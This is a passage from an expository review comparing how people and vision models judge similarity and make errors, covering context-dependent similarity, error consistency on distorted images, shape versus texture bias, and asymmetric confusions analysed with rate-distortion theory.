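Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, used these judgments to train a model whose similarities change with context. They turned each trial into six triplets, each with the two chosen images and one of the six unchosen ones. The central image served as the context, and the unchosen image as the odd one out. They removed triplets with two images of the same ImageNet class, which left about 1.26 million, and used about 126,000 of those for testing.

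A pretrained vision model first turns each image into an embedding of 768 numbers. A learned linear transformation then adjusts the embeddings of the three triplet images and rescales them to length 1. The similarity of images i and j in context c is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ, with A_c = B_cᵀ B_c

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted embeddings and A_c is a 768-by-768 table of weights. If A_c had ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula would give ordinary cosine similarity. Other values on the diagonal strengthen or weaken individual features, much as Nosofsky's weights do. Values off the diagonal let the model stretch the space in any direction. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond human attention, since people can only stretch certain fixed dimensions.

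A single linear layer computes B_c, which has 16 or 32 rows, from the context image's embedding. The model then uses the similarities to pick the odd one out, as usual. Training adjusts the layer and the transformation to predict the human choices, with penalties for moving too far from the original similarities.

Dividing the coordinates in the earlier example by 10 gives embeddings of length 1: (0.6, 0.8) for the cart, (1, 0) for the dog and (0, 1) for the canoe. Their cosine similarities are 0.8 for cart and canoe, 0.6 for cart and dog, and 0 for dog and canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. Suppose a picture of a deer produces a table A_c with 1.5 for animals, 0.5 for vehicles and zeros off the diagonal. The similarity of cart and dog rises to 0.9 and that of cart and canoe falls to 0.4, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

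These numbers are invented, but Born and colleagues show the same reversal with real photographs. Without context, their model grouped the horse-drawn cart with the canoe and left out the dog. With a deer as the context, the model left out the canoe, matching the human choice. In a plot of the embeddings, the cart moved from the vehicles towards the animals.

They tested the vision models ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP (which was trained on images with text). They also tested a human-aligned version of each, fine-tuned with a method called AligNet. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each version matched the human choice.

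| Base model | Unchanged | With the linear transformation | With the context as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

The context added 7 to 10 percentage points in every case. Born and colleagues describe the relative gain as up to 15%, but in their table it ranges from 11% to 17%. The human-aligned versions gained about as much as the originals, so the earlier fine-tuning had not already supplied what the context provides.

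### How much of the gain is just seeing the question?

People in this experiment picked the two images most like the central image, rather than picking an odd one out. In the deer example, the canoe is the "odd one out" only because the participant found the dog and the cart more like a deer. A model that isn't given the deer lacks the image that the participant compared the others to. It still does better than chance, since two images that resemble a third often resemble each other, but a model that is given the deer should do better.

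The obvious control is to compare each of the three images with the context image and leave out the least similar. Born and colleagues don't report this comparison in the main paper or the appendices.

Roads and Love's figures allow a rough estimate of the control's score. The control gets a triplet right if it ranks both chosen images above the unchosen one. With about 75% of single comparisons right, it would get between 50% and 75% of triplets right, and about 57% if its errors were independent. The true figure is probably higher than 57%, because both comparisons involve the same unchosen image, so their errors tend to occur together. The score could also differ on Born and colleagues' triplets, since they removed those with two images of one class. Still, ResNet-50, a 2015 network not trained on human choices, might match the best unchanged model in the table and could come close to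 the best result with context.

The context mechanism can reproduce this control. If the linear layer copies the deer's embedding into one row of B_c and fills the other rows with zeros, the similarity of two images becomes the product of their similarities to the deer. If those similarities are positive, the pair with the highest product leaves out the image least like the deer. Training may well have found something better, but we can't tell from the reported accuracies how much of the gain comes from attention to different features and how much from a direct comparison with the central image.

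Direct comparison reached high accuracy in an older experiment. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, predicted which of two bird pictures people would find more similar to a third. The unadjusted embeddings of VGG16 predicted 67.8% of the choices, and a learned linear transformation, the same for every picture, raised this to 90.3%. Accuracy was lower for pictures not used in training. The context model may also be less accurate on new images, because Born and colleagues split the training and test data by trial, not by image. The bird pictures also covered only four families, a much narrower subject than ImageNet, so the 90.3% is a poor guide to the score to expect on ImageNet.

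Relabelling the trials also assumes that the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the unchosen one, a problem that Born and colleagues partly acknowledge. Roads and Love point out that a beer bottle can seem similar to cigarettes, because both are age-restricted, and to a soda, because both are drinks. If someone picked the cigarettes and the soda and left out a glass of milk, the relabelled data would make the milk the odd one out, although soda is plainly more like milk than like cigarettes.

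The central image is also a different kind of context from Tversky's extra face. The extra face was one of the options, whereas the central image is what people compare the options with. In Roads and Love's trials, the equivalent of the extra face is the rest of the eight options, and each of Born and colleagues' triplets discards five of those. The original data might allow a test of Tversky's effect, if enough trials repeat the same central image and the same two options while the other options vary.

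The six base models did not shift with context on their own, whatever the right control would show. Each model's embeddings of the dog and the cart stay the same whether or not a deer is nearby. The shift comes from a layer trained on more than a million triplets derived from human choices. The experiment shows that the embeddings contain information such a layer can usefully reweight.

### Naming the respect in words

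A model that takes several images and a question together can, in principle, change which images it treats as alike without an added layer. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) tested this by stating the context in words. They showed people three generated images and asked which differed most in a given aspect, such as colour, pose or background. The dataset has about a million votes on 24,342 triplets, with roughly ten aspects per triplet.

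This design avoids the main problem with the relabelled trials, because people actually chose an odd one out and both they and the models knew the aspect. Since the same three images recur under different aspects, a model with one fixed similarity for each pair must give the same answer every time. Wang and colleagues found that even the strongest current vision-language models (language models that accept images) often disagreed with the human consensus about a named aspect. Fine-tuning one such model on the votes narrowed the gap considerably. So even when Goodman's question, "similar in what respect?", has an explicit answer, these models don't yet reliably compare images in that respect.

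*Context-Sensitive Semantic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Giallanza and Campbell, 2024) found that, for text, leading language models of the time treated the same item differently in different contexts and tasks, as people do. Embeddings from separate text-embedding models shifted less, so tests of embeddings alone can miss context effects as well as asymmetries.

### Context in the training data

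Context also matters when researchers use similarity judgments to train a model. In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, presented at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of medical pathology images and household items while varying the context of the rating task. They then trained vision models on the judgments from each condition. The models' performance differed widely between conditions, though the conference abstract gives no figures. The researchers also warn that performance alone may be a poor measure of whether a model represents images as people do.

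The differences might arise because one context draws people's attention to features that help a model with new images, or because it makes their answers more consistent and so gives the model less noisy data. Comparing each model with the noise ceiling for its own condition would help distinguish these explanations.

In *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging*, the same group (Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues, 2026) asked people and vision-language models to pick the odd one out among three microscope images of tissue. The three images show the same disease in the narrow condition, the same tissue with different diseases in the intermediate condition, and different tissues and diseases in the broad condition. A model trained only on broad triplets could learn to separate liver from lung without learning which differences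 within the liver matter to people. The THINGS triplets have the same limitation because most of them are broad in this sense.

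## Whether people and models fail on the same distorted images

Recognition errors are another way to compare people with models, and they don't require anyone to judge similarity. If two observers rely on the same features, a distortion that removes those features should make them fail on the same images.

### Seventeen kinds of distortion

Most of this research uses pictures that Robert Geirhos and colleagues distorted and tested over several years. The 2021 version has 16 everyday categories and 17 kinds of distortion, most of them at several strengths, with 160 to 640 pictures at each strength. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 networks and, typically, four to six people classified the pictures in each experiment.

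Participants worked in a laboratory and followed the timed procedure of the 2017 study. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, which is too short to look around it. This makes the comparison fairer to a network that processes the image in a single pass. Viewing distance also matters, because leaning back from a blurred image changes how blurred it looks.

Some distortions remove part of the signal. Low-pass filtering blurs the picture, high-pass filtering keeps only the fine edges, and contrast reduction makes light and dark areas more alike. Others add random noise, rotate the picture, or shift its parts slightly so that contours smear (the "Eidolon" distortions). Still others change the object's surface but keep its shape, as in sketches, silhouettes and photographs repainted in the style of a painting.

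People cope well with many of these distortions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 14 of them and found that people's accuracy on sketches and on images rotated 90 degrees did not differ significantly from their accuracy on unchanged images. People still did better than chance at 3% of full contrast, but not at 1%.

### Error consistency, worked through

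Error consistency compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person gets 80% of 200 pictures right and a network gets 70% right, with these (invented) results:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 125 | 35 |
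| Person wrong | 15 | 25 |

The person and the network agreed on 150 of the 200 pictures, so the observed agreement is 0.75. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the expected agreement is 0.62. The error consistency is (0.75 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.34. The person and the network were both wrong on 25 pictures, about twice the 12 expected by chance.

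The score is 1 if two observers get the same pictures right and wrong, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if they tend to fail on different pictures. But it can reach 1 only if both observers are equally accurate. Here the person is right on 20 more pictures than the network, so they must disagree on at least 20. Even if the network failed on every picture the person failed on, the score would be only 0.74. If one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, the score is always 0.

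Klein and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading of error consistency, in which the network copies the person's result (right or wrong) on some share of the pictures and is right at random on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share copied. If not, the share also depends on who copies whom. In the example, the network would have to copy the person on 41% of the pictures, or the person copy the network on 31%. If people get half the pictures right, error consistency equals the share the network copies, whatever the network's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using pictures of this difficulty to compare networks of different accuracy.

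Two observers can fail on the same pictures because some pictures are hard, for example if the object is tiny or half hidden. An error consistency score above 0 is therefore weak evidence of a shared strategy. It is more useful to compare the score with the one two people get on the same pictures. Error consistency also ignores what the wrong answers were, so a network that calls a blurred cat a truck counts as agreeing with a person who calls it a dog.

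### The findings of 2020 and 2021

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) summarizes the two main findings of the 2020 paper by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann that introduced the measure to this field. Agreement between networks and people was very low, and different networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The second finding was more surprising because the networks differed in design. It suggested that standard training leads networks to a common way of recognizing objects that differs from ours.

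In 2021, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 networks in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Networks trained on larger and more varied image collections agreed more with people, and a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method agreed most. People still agreed more with one another than with any network.

The networks tested in both papers are now outdated, but the papers' data and measure are still in use. Later work has mostly supported the finding of a gap between networks and people, though it has changed the explanation. There has been less support for the claim that networks are unusually similar to one another.

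### How precise are the scores?

The early papers often reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculated the margins by bootstrapping, which uses the data to estimate how much a result would vary. For the example above, a researcher would draw 200 pictures at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After doing this thousands of times, the researcher would take the middle 95% of the scores as the confidence interval. A standard formula gives nearly the same interval here, about 0.20 to 0.48.

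That is a wide range. Even with 400 pictures, the interval in Klein and colleagues' simulations is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 data. The published 2021 scores are more precise because each averages over several people, then over the strengths of each distortion, then over the distortions. Klein and colleagues repeated this whole calculation for each of 10,000 resamples.

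The gap between people and networks survived. But no network's interval was separate from those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data don't settle which of two similarly ranked networks is closer to people. The ranking as a whole was fairly stable. Its average agreement with the resampled rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.88. Since τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, a typical pair of networks kept its order about 94% of the time. (The paper gives 88%, which is τ itself.)

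They also examined Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their resemblance to brains and behaviour and uses the same human data. A CLIP-trained transformer was again first, but any of the top ten could have been second. The leaderboard doesn't store networks' answers to individual pictures, so they calculated these intervals from simulated answers.

I would treat the intervals as too wide for comparing two networks. All the networks classified the same pictures, so a few odd pictures may raise or lower both scores together. Resampling the difference between the scores could then reveal a reliable difference even where the separate intervals overlap. I would also expect the intervals to understate the overall uncertainty in each score, because the method resamples only pictures and leaves out how much the scores would change with another four to six observers.

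For new experiments, Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never more than 90%. With 1,000 pictures, the interval in the example would shrink to about 0.28–0.41.

### Unequal accuracy and biased answers

Qian and colleagues tried to separate the causes that a low score can have. In signal detection theory, an observer choosing between two categories weighs the evidence for each picture and compares the result, called the decision variable, with a cut-off. Two observers might weigh the evidence in the same way but use different cut-offs.

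For example, suppose two observers classify four photographs of planes as "plane" or "car". For both observers, the evidence for "plane" in the four photographs is 1, 2, 3 and 4. One answers "plane" whenever the evidence exceeds 0.5 and gets all four right. The other answers "plane" only when it exceeds 2.5 and gets two right. Their error consistency is 0 because one observer made no errors, even though the correlation between their decision variables is 1.

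To calculate this decision variable correlation, Qian and colleagues take the activations of a network's last hidden layer, or the firing rates of recorded neurons, and reduce them to 25 dimensions. They then find the direction that best separates two categories, such as planes and cars. Each picture's position along this direction is its decision variable. They correlate two observers' decision variables for the planes, do the same for the cars, and average the results over all pairs of categories. They calculate the correlation separately for each category because any two competent observers would otherwise correlate highly just by putting planes at one end and cars at the other.

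Applying the same theory to Geirhos and colleagues' pictures reduced to edges, they found two problems with the original scores.

Unequal accuracy was one reason agreement was low. If two observers' accuracies differ by d, their error consistency can't exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), which is 0.45 for a difference of 30 percentage points and 0.20 for a difference of 50. People were far more accurate than many of the networks, so part of the low agreement was unavoidable. The limit may also explain some of the progress in 2021, because networks trained on more data were more accurate on distorted pictures, which raised their limit.

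The other problem was that the averaging used to turn a network's 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 categories biased the networks toward certain answers. Networks biased toward the same answers will be right and wrong on many of the same pictures, however they classify the rest. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on each network's features, the agreement between networks was no longer unusually high.

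Whether such a bias should count depends on the purpose. Someone who uses the network with its original 1,000 classes will get the biased answers, so the bias is part of its behaviour. But the bias reveals little about which pictures the network treats as alike. The similarity-choice rule likewise separates response bias from similarity.

Qian and colleagues' own comparison used recordings from two visual areas of two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes, including boats, chairs and faces. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a monkey and each of 43 ImageNet networks. Error consistency, calculated with trained classifiers on the same data, showed a similar gap (0.22 between the monkeys, 0.13 between networks and monkeys). Pairs of networks averaged 0.23, about the same as the two monkeys, so this comparison still found a gap between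 networks and primates but no special similarity among networks.

More accurate networks were less like the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and the similarity score. Networks trained on larger datasets had an average similarity score of only 0.24. This seems to contradict the 2021 finding, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way. The monkeys saw undistorted objects and didn't have to name them. There were only two monkeys, and the researchers recorded 100 neurons in each. The researchers also chose the direction that separates the categories, so the result describes the classifications a network's features could support, not the answers the network gives.

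### Distortions that are rare on the web

Noisy or blurred photographs were unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet, but not to those trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blur, noise and compression errors are common. If a web-trained network does well on blurred pictures, it may have generalized to a new distortion, or it may have been trained on many blurred pictures.

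*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses six new distortions that hardly ever occur online. Each was applied at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, which overlap only partly with the original 16. Nineteen people classified 11,400 pictures in a dark cabin, viewing each from 65 centimetres for 2.5 seconds, over ten times as long as in the earlier experiments. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the five strengths.

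| Distortion | What it does | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a photograph of similar colour | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short strokes | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 40.4 | 81.0 |
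| Stickers | covers the picture with patches of other photographs | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Across all six distortions, the best model got 67.5% right, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 54.1%. This reversed the accuracy gap from the original experiments, in which people were well ahead of most networks.

As the models became more accurate, their errors did not become more like people's. Li and colleagues give the error consistency between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45 in the caption of their graph and 0 to 0.4 in the text. Both ranges are similar to that of much older networks. Where stickers or shapes cover most of the object, Li and colleagues suspect that the best models use whatever background is still visible. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. A model that recognizes a boat from a strip of water will be right on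 many pictures that people get wrong, which raises its accuracy without making its errors more like people's.

Each picture has only one human answer, so nobody can calculate how well two people agree. Without that baseline, a score of 0.45 might be far below the human level or fairly close to it.

Mixing easy and hard pictures in one calculation can also raise error consistency. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with the full list of human answers. If that list combines all five distortion strengths, some of the agreement arises simply because people and models both do worse on stronger distortions. Suppose a person and a model each get 95% of the mild pictures and 10% of the severe ones right, with unrelated errors within each group. Over an equal mixture, their error consistency would be 0.72. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the 2021 scores separately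 at each strength, so equal LAION-C and 2021 scores may not mean the same thing.

### Matching the difficulty for people

A blur of 5 and a rotation of 90 degrees are program settings with no common scale of strength, and averaging over all settings mixes easily recognizable images with unrecognizable ones. Xu and colleagues put the distortions on one scale by measuring how much each one lowers human accuracy.

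They first convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%. A distortion's score is the average logit for the distorted pictures minus the average for undistorted ones, divided by the standard deviation for undistorted ones. People's logits for undistorted pictures average 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 70% (a logit of 0.85) scores −4.6, and one that lowers it to 50% (a logit of 0) scores −7.6.

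A clustering method divided the 14 distortions, at all their strengths, into four groups. The "reference" group contains undistorted and barely distorted pictures. Accuracy falls moderately in the "near" group and a lot in the "far" group. The "extreme" group turned out to contain exactly the conditions in which people performed at chance. Xu and colleagues excluded it when they ranked the models, because comparing a model's errors with people's means little when people can get almost no information from the pictures.

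They also measured whether two observers who both fail on a picture give the same wrong answer. This measure, misclassification agreement, uses the same formula as error consistency, but it counts only the pictures that both got wrong and defines agreement as choosing the same category. In the earlier example, the person and the network both failed on 25 pictures. If they gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, their observed agreement is 0.40. If their general preferences among the wrong answers would make their answers match 10% of the time, the misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.33. Finding out which categories people and models confuse, and in which direction, requires a full confusion matrix.

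The two measures can give different results. At low contrast, people agreed strongly on which pictures they could recognize but much less on what the others showed. Under one of the Eidolon distortions, people failed on different pictures, but when two of them failed on the same one, they often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues describe such pictures as containing a false lead, an alternative that the distortion happens to suggest. These shared wrong answers are more informative about similarity than error consistency is, since the category people wrongly choose presumably resembles the correct one.

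To rank 31 models, they averaged the two measures and divided the result by the corresponding value for pairs of people. The order of the model families depended on the difficulty:

| Difficulty for people | Closer to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Near | vision-language models, convolutional networks | vision transformers |
| Far | vision-language models, vision transformers | convolutional networks |

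The vision-language models were CLIP and BLIP, which learned from images with text. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other at either level. Convolutional networks did worst on the far group, where their error consistency with people was close to zero for blurred and noisy images. The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers, but its results and abstract agree with the table.

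Part of that collapse probably occurs because unequal accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. Xu and colleagues matched the distortions by how hard they are for people, not for networks. In the 2017 experiment, people tolerated several times as much noise as the networks did at the same accuracy. If people got 46% of the pictures right at some noise level while a convolutional network guessed among the 16 categories, the network's error consistency with people couldn't exceed about 0.15, and dividing by the human score wouldn't remove this limit. The result shows that these networks stop behaving like people under severe distortion, but not whether they would fail on the same pictures if the noise were mild enough for them to recognize as many as people do.

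The families also differ in training as well as design. All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, and the vision-language models on far larger collections of pictures with text, so the differences in the table could come from either, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among their nine transformers, though a single model is unlikely to have changed the ranking. A safer conclusion is that the ranking on mild distortions doesn't hold for severe ones, and a single average over all strengths hides this change.

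### Shape without texture, and texture without shape

A common explanation for networks' unusual errors is texture bias, which means that networks tend to rely on surface patterns such as fur, while people rely more on overall shape. The best way to test whether people and networks use different features is with images that contain only one kind of feature.

In an early test, Baker, Lu and colleagues filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface of a different object (*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, 2018). VGG-19 gave the shape's category as its first answer for only 5 of the 40. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among the network's 1,000 classes. Shape counted for more than texture with manufactured objects, but for less with animals.

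In another experiment, the researchers rearranged objects so that the local features survived but the overall shape did not. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while networks gave the same answers as they had for the intact shapes. When the researchers altered only the small details of the outline, people had no difficulty, but the networks were no longer accurate. The networks therefore used contours, but only over short stretches. This limitation is more than a preference for texture, because it would make a network fail on a silhouette with roughened edges even if the image had no texture.

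Newer networks have a milder form of the same weakness. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five leading networks on computer-generated objects with another object's texture. When only the outer contour indicated the shape, the networks classified 35% of the objects correctly by shape and 27% by texture. People got 87% right when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture.

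As the paper acknowledges, people were told to attend to one property at a time, while each network gave a single set of probabilities. The human figures therefore measure ability, while the network figures combine ability with preference. But the networks' two figures add up to only about 61%, so people would still have been well ahead even if every texture answer had been a correct shape answer. These networks also chose shape slightly more often than texture. Their main weakness was therefore in recognizing the shape, which a measure of bias would understate because it only compares the two kinds of answer.

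Researchers disagree on the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks that process a picture in a single pass, and that more training data won't remove it. Kayyam also describes the research as split, partly because studies use different methods.

A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 suggests that the problem isn't limited to one network design. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. In a third version, many small objects filled the picture, which kept the inner details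 but destroyed the usual outline.

When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. None of them fully reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, but that is a demanding standard, because one person may not fully reproduce the average pattern of other people either. The silhouette result is more informative because the difference was in the same direction across a very large sample of networks.

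The stickers and geometric shapes in LAION-C hide most of an object's outline but leave scraps of texture and background, and on these images the best models beat the best person. People do better than models on silhouettes, which keep only the outline. Both results fit the explanation that networks get more from local detail and people more from the overall form. Either people or models can therefore be more accurate on distorted images, depending on whether the distortion preserves form or local detail.

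## Which category is mistaken for which, and in which direction

A confusion matrix, unlike error consistency, shows which wrong answers an observer gave. It also shows the direction of the errors, such as whether the observer mistakes cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats.

### Two observers with the same accuracy

Suppose two observers each classify 100 pictures of every category in the tables below, and both get 70 right in each. The first observer's errors go everywhere:

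| Picture shown | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 70 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| dog | 12 | 70 | 10 | 8 |
| car | 8 | 8 | 70 | 14 |
| truck | 8 | 10 | 12 | 70 |

The second observer mistakes everything else for a dog:

| Picture shown | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| car | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

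Caglar and colleagues describe such differences with two numbers. Breadth is the share of category pairs in which the two directions of confusion differ at all. Strength is the average size of the difference among those pairs.

The first observer mistakes 14% of cats for dogs and 12% of dogs for cats, a difference of 0.02. The difference is the same for all six pairs, so the breadth is 1 and the strength is 0.02. For the second observer, the two error rates differ by 0.20 in each of the three pairs that include dogs. The other three pairs have no errors in either direction, so the breadth is 0.5 and the strength is 0.20.

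The direction of the mistakes matters to anyone who uses the answers. The two observers are right equally often overall, but when the first says "dog", the picture shows a dog 69% of the time, compared with 44% for the second.

### People and networks on the same degraded photographs

Caglar and colleagues compared how people and neural networks sorted photographs into the same 16 categories, using about 83,000 human answers. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 networks trained on pictures distorted in various ways. The researchers made one confusion matrix for each network in each condition, and one from people's pooled answers in each condition, which gave 1,569 matrices for networks and 81 for people.

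Breadth averaged 0.712 for people and 0.535 for networks, and strength averaged 0.042 for people and 0.141 for networks. People's asymmetries were therefore more widespread but much weaker. More than three quarters of the network matrices came from one group of distortion-trained ResNet-50s, so the network averages mostly describe that group. The three standard networks differed from people in the same way, though:

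| Group | Breadth | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 | 56% |
| Three standard networks | 0.45–0.46 | 0.12–0.15 | 50–52% |
| ResNet-50, trained on single distortions | 0.50 | 0.030 | 79% |
| ResNet-50, trained on mixtures of noise | 0.58 | 0.025 | 78% |

The networks' most common wrong answer changed with how the images were distorted. ResNet-152 favoured "dog" under one of the Eidolon distortions, "bottle", "chair" and "clock" when only fine edges remained, and "dog" and "keyboard" under random noise. People's most common wrong answer was much more stable. Within a given condition, however, the networks' errors were more concentrated. The most common wrong answer's share of errors was 28 percentage points above chance for networks and 9 for people.

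Training on single distortions or on mixtures of noise brought strength down to the human level or slightly below, but breadth stayed well below that level. Caglar and colleagues conclude that these networks show a third pattern, which is narrow and weak. Part of this pattern may reflect the networks' higher accuracy. Both groups of networks made about half as many errors as people, and fewer errors leave more category pairs with no errors in either direction.

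Breadth has a more general problem, because it counts any difference between the two directions, including differences due to chance. If an observer had no real asymmetry and made an average of one error in each wrong cell of the matrix, the two directions would still differ in about 69% of pairs by chance. At half an error per cell, they would differ in about 53%. These percentages are close to the observed breadths for people and networks, so breadth may mostly measure how many pairs receive any errors. When Caglar and colleagues thinned the pooled human data to one person's number of trials, breadth fell to 0.33.

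The evidence that people have a real tendency to confuse most pairs of categories more in one direction is therefore weaker than it first appears. The evidence that networks concentrate their errors is stronger, because the comparison of top categories adjusted for the number of errors.

Caglar and colleagues then tested 15 newer networks from the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues. Six of them, including CLIP, rank among the most human-like on error consistency, but their breadth was 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. An overall asymmetry index, which runs from 0 (symmetric errors) to 1.41 (entirely one-way errors), was 1.30 for these networks and 0.88 for people.

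So a network can fail on many of the same pictures as people and still give different wrong answers. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the human matrices had about 308 answers per category and the network matrices about 77, and fewer answers lower breadth and raise the index. Reducing the human data to 77 answers per category would make the comparison fairer.

Three networks, including a vision transformer, also made concentrated errors in an experiment with all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Their errors on each category were spread over the equivalent of 4 to 24 others, compared with about 46 in simulated data with diffuse errors. The experiment didn't include human answers for comparison. People might concentrate their errors too, since someone who misidentifies a husky would probably name one of a few similar breeds.

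### Errors as the price of limited information

In rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, errors result from limits on how much information can be passed on. *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (Sims, 2018) uses this theory to derive a version of Shepard's law.

Suppose a bird has to tell poisonous butterflies from edible ones. Its senses and brain can pass on only so much information about each butterfly, so it will make some mistakes. Each kind of mistake has a cost. The theory asks which pattern of answers has the lowest average cost for a given amount of information, and the solution has the form

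P(y | x) = p(y) × exp(−λ × cost(x, y)) / [sum of the same product over all answers]

Here x is the true category, y is the answer, and p(y) is how often the bird gives that answer overall. A larger λ means that more information gets through. If the two kinds of butterfly are equally common, a mistake in either direction costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing, the results are:

| λ | Wrong answers | Information passed on, in bits |
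|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.87 |

Plotting the information against the average cost of errors gives the rate-distortion curve. In the formula, p(y) acts as a response bias and exp(−λ × cost) as a similarity. If the cost of confusing two items equals their distance in psychological space, similarity falls exponentially with distance, as Shepard proposed.

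Mistaking one category for another can be worse than the reverse mistake. Eating a poisonous butterfly is worse than passing up an edible one, so a bird that minimizes its losses should mistake edible butterflies for poisonous ones more often than the reverse. Sims tested this idea on data from an experiment in which people identified the loudness of tones. The loss function inferred from people's errors was asymmetric when overestimates lost more points than underestimates, and symmetric when the penalties were equal.

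Sims also fitted the theory to confusions among tastes, colours, shapes and other items, and an exponential gradient fitted almost perfectly. The close fit is limited evidence for the theory, because the fitting procedure infers the penalty for each confusion from the same data. A better test used spoken consonants in six levels of noise, where the theory predicted the steepness of each gradient from the amount of information transmitted. The JPEG image format also produced an exponential gradient when Sims treated its changes to pixels as confusions, so such a gradient doesn't show that a system represents categories as people do.

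### What remains after accounting for accuracy

In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) inferred rate-distortion curves for people and 18 networks. They summarized each curve by its slope, curvature (how unevenly the slope changes) and the area under it. High curvature means performance holds up for a while and then collapses.

Most families of networks had curves that were steeper and bent more sharply than people's, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. CLIP, for example, was about as accurate as people, but its curve was steeper and bent more sharply. Vision transformers as a group did not differ reliably from people in curvature, but their confusions departed the most from an exponential gradient, with a typical error of 0.047, against 0.008 for people. The sizes of the curvature differences mean little on their own, because curvature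 can change by a factor of up to 10,000 depending on the range of λ used to trace the curve.

In the real data, Caglar and colleagues found that accuracy explains most of the connection between asymmetric confusions and the shape of the curve. Among the distortion-trained networks, more asymmetry went with a smaller area under the curve (a correlation of −0.73), but the relation changed sign after adjustment for accuracy. The three standard networks and people showed no reliable relation after the adjustment.

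The evidence for a connection at equal accuracy therefore comes mainly from simulations. Caglar and colleagues built artificial observers with 16 categories, in which the penalty for mistaking one category for another differed from the penalty for the reverse mistake. Some observers had small differences across many pairs, while others had strong biases towards a few categories. After adjustment for accuracy, increasing the asymmetry enlarged the area under the curve for the first kind of observer and shrank it for the second, in all 15 combinations of settings.

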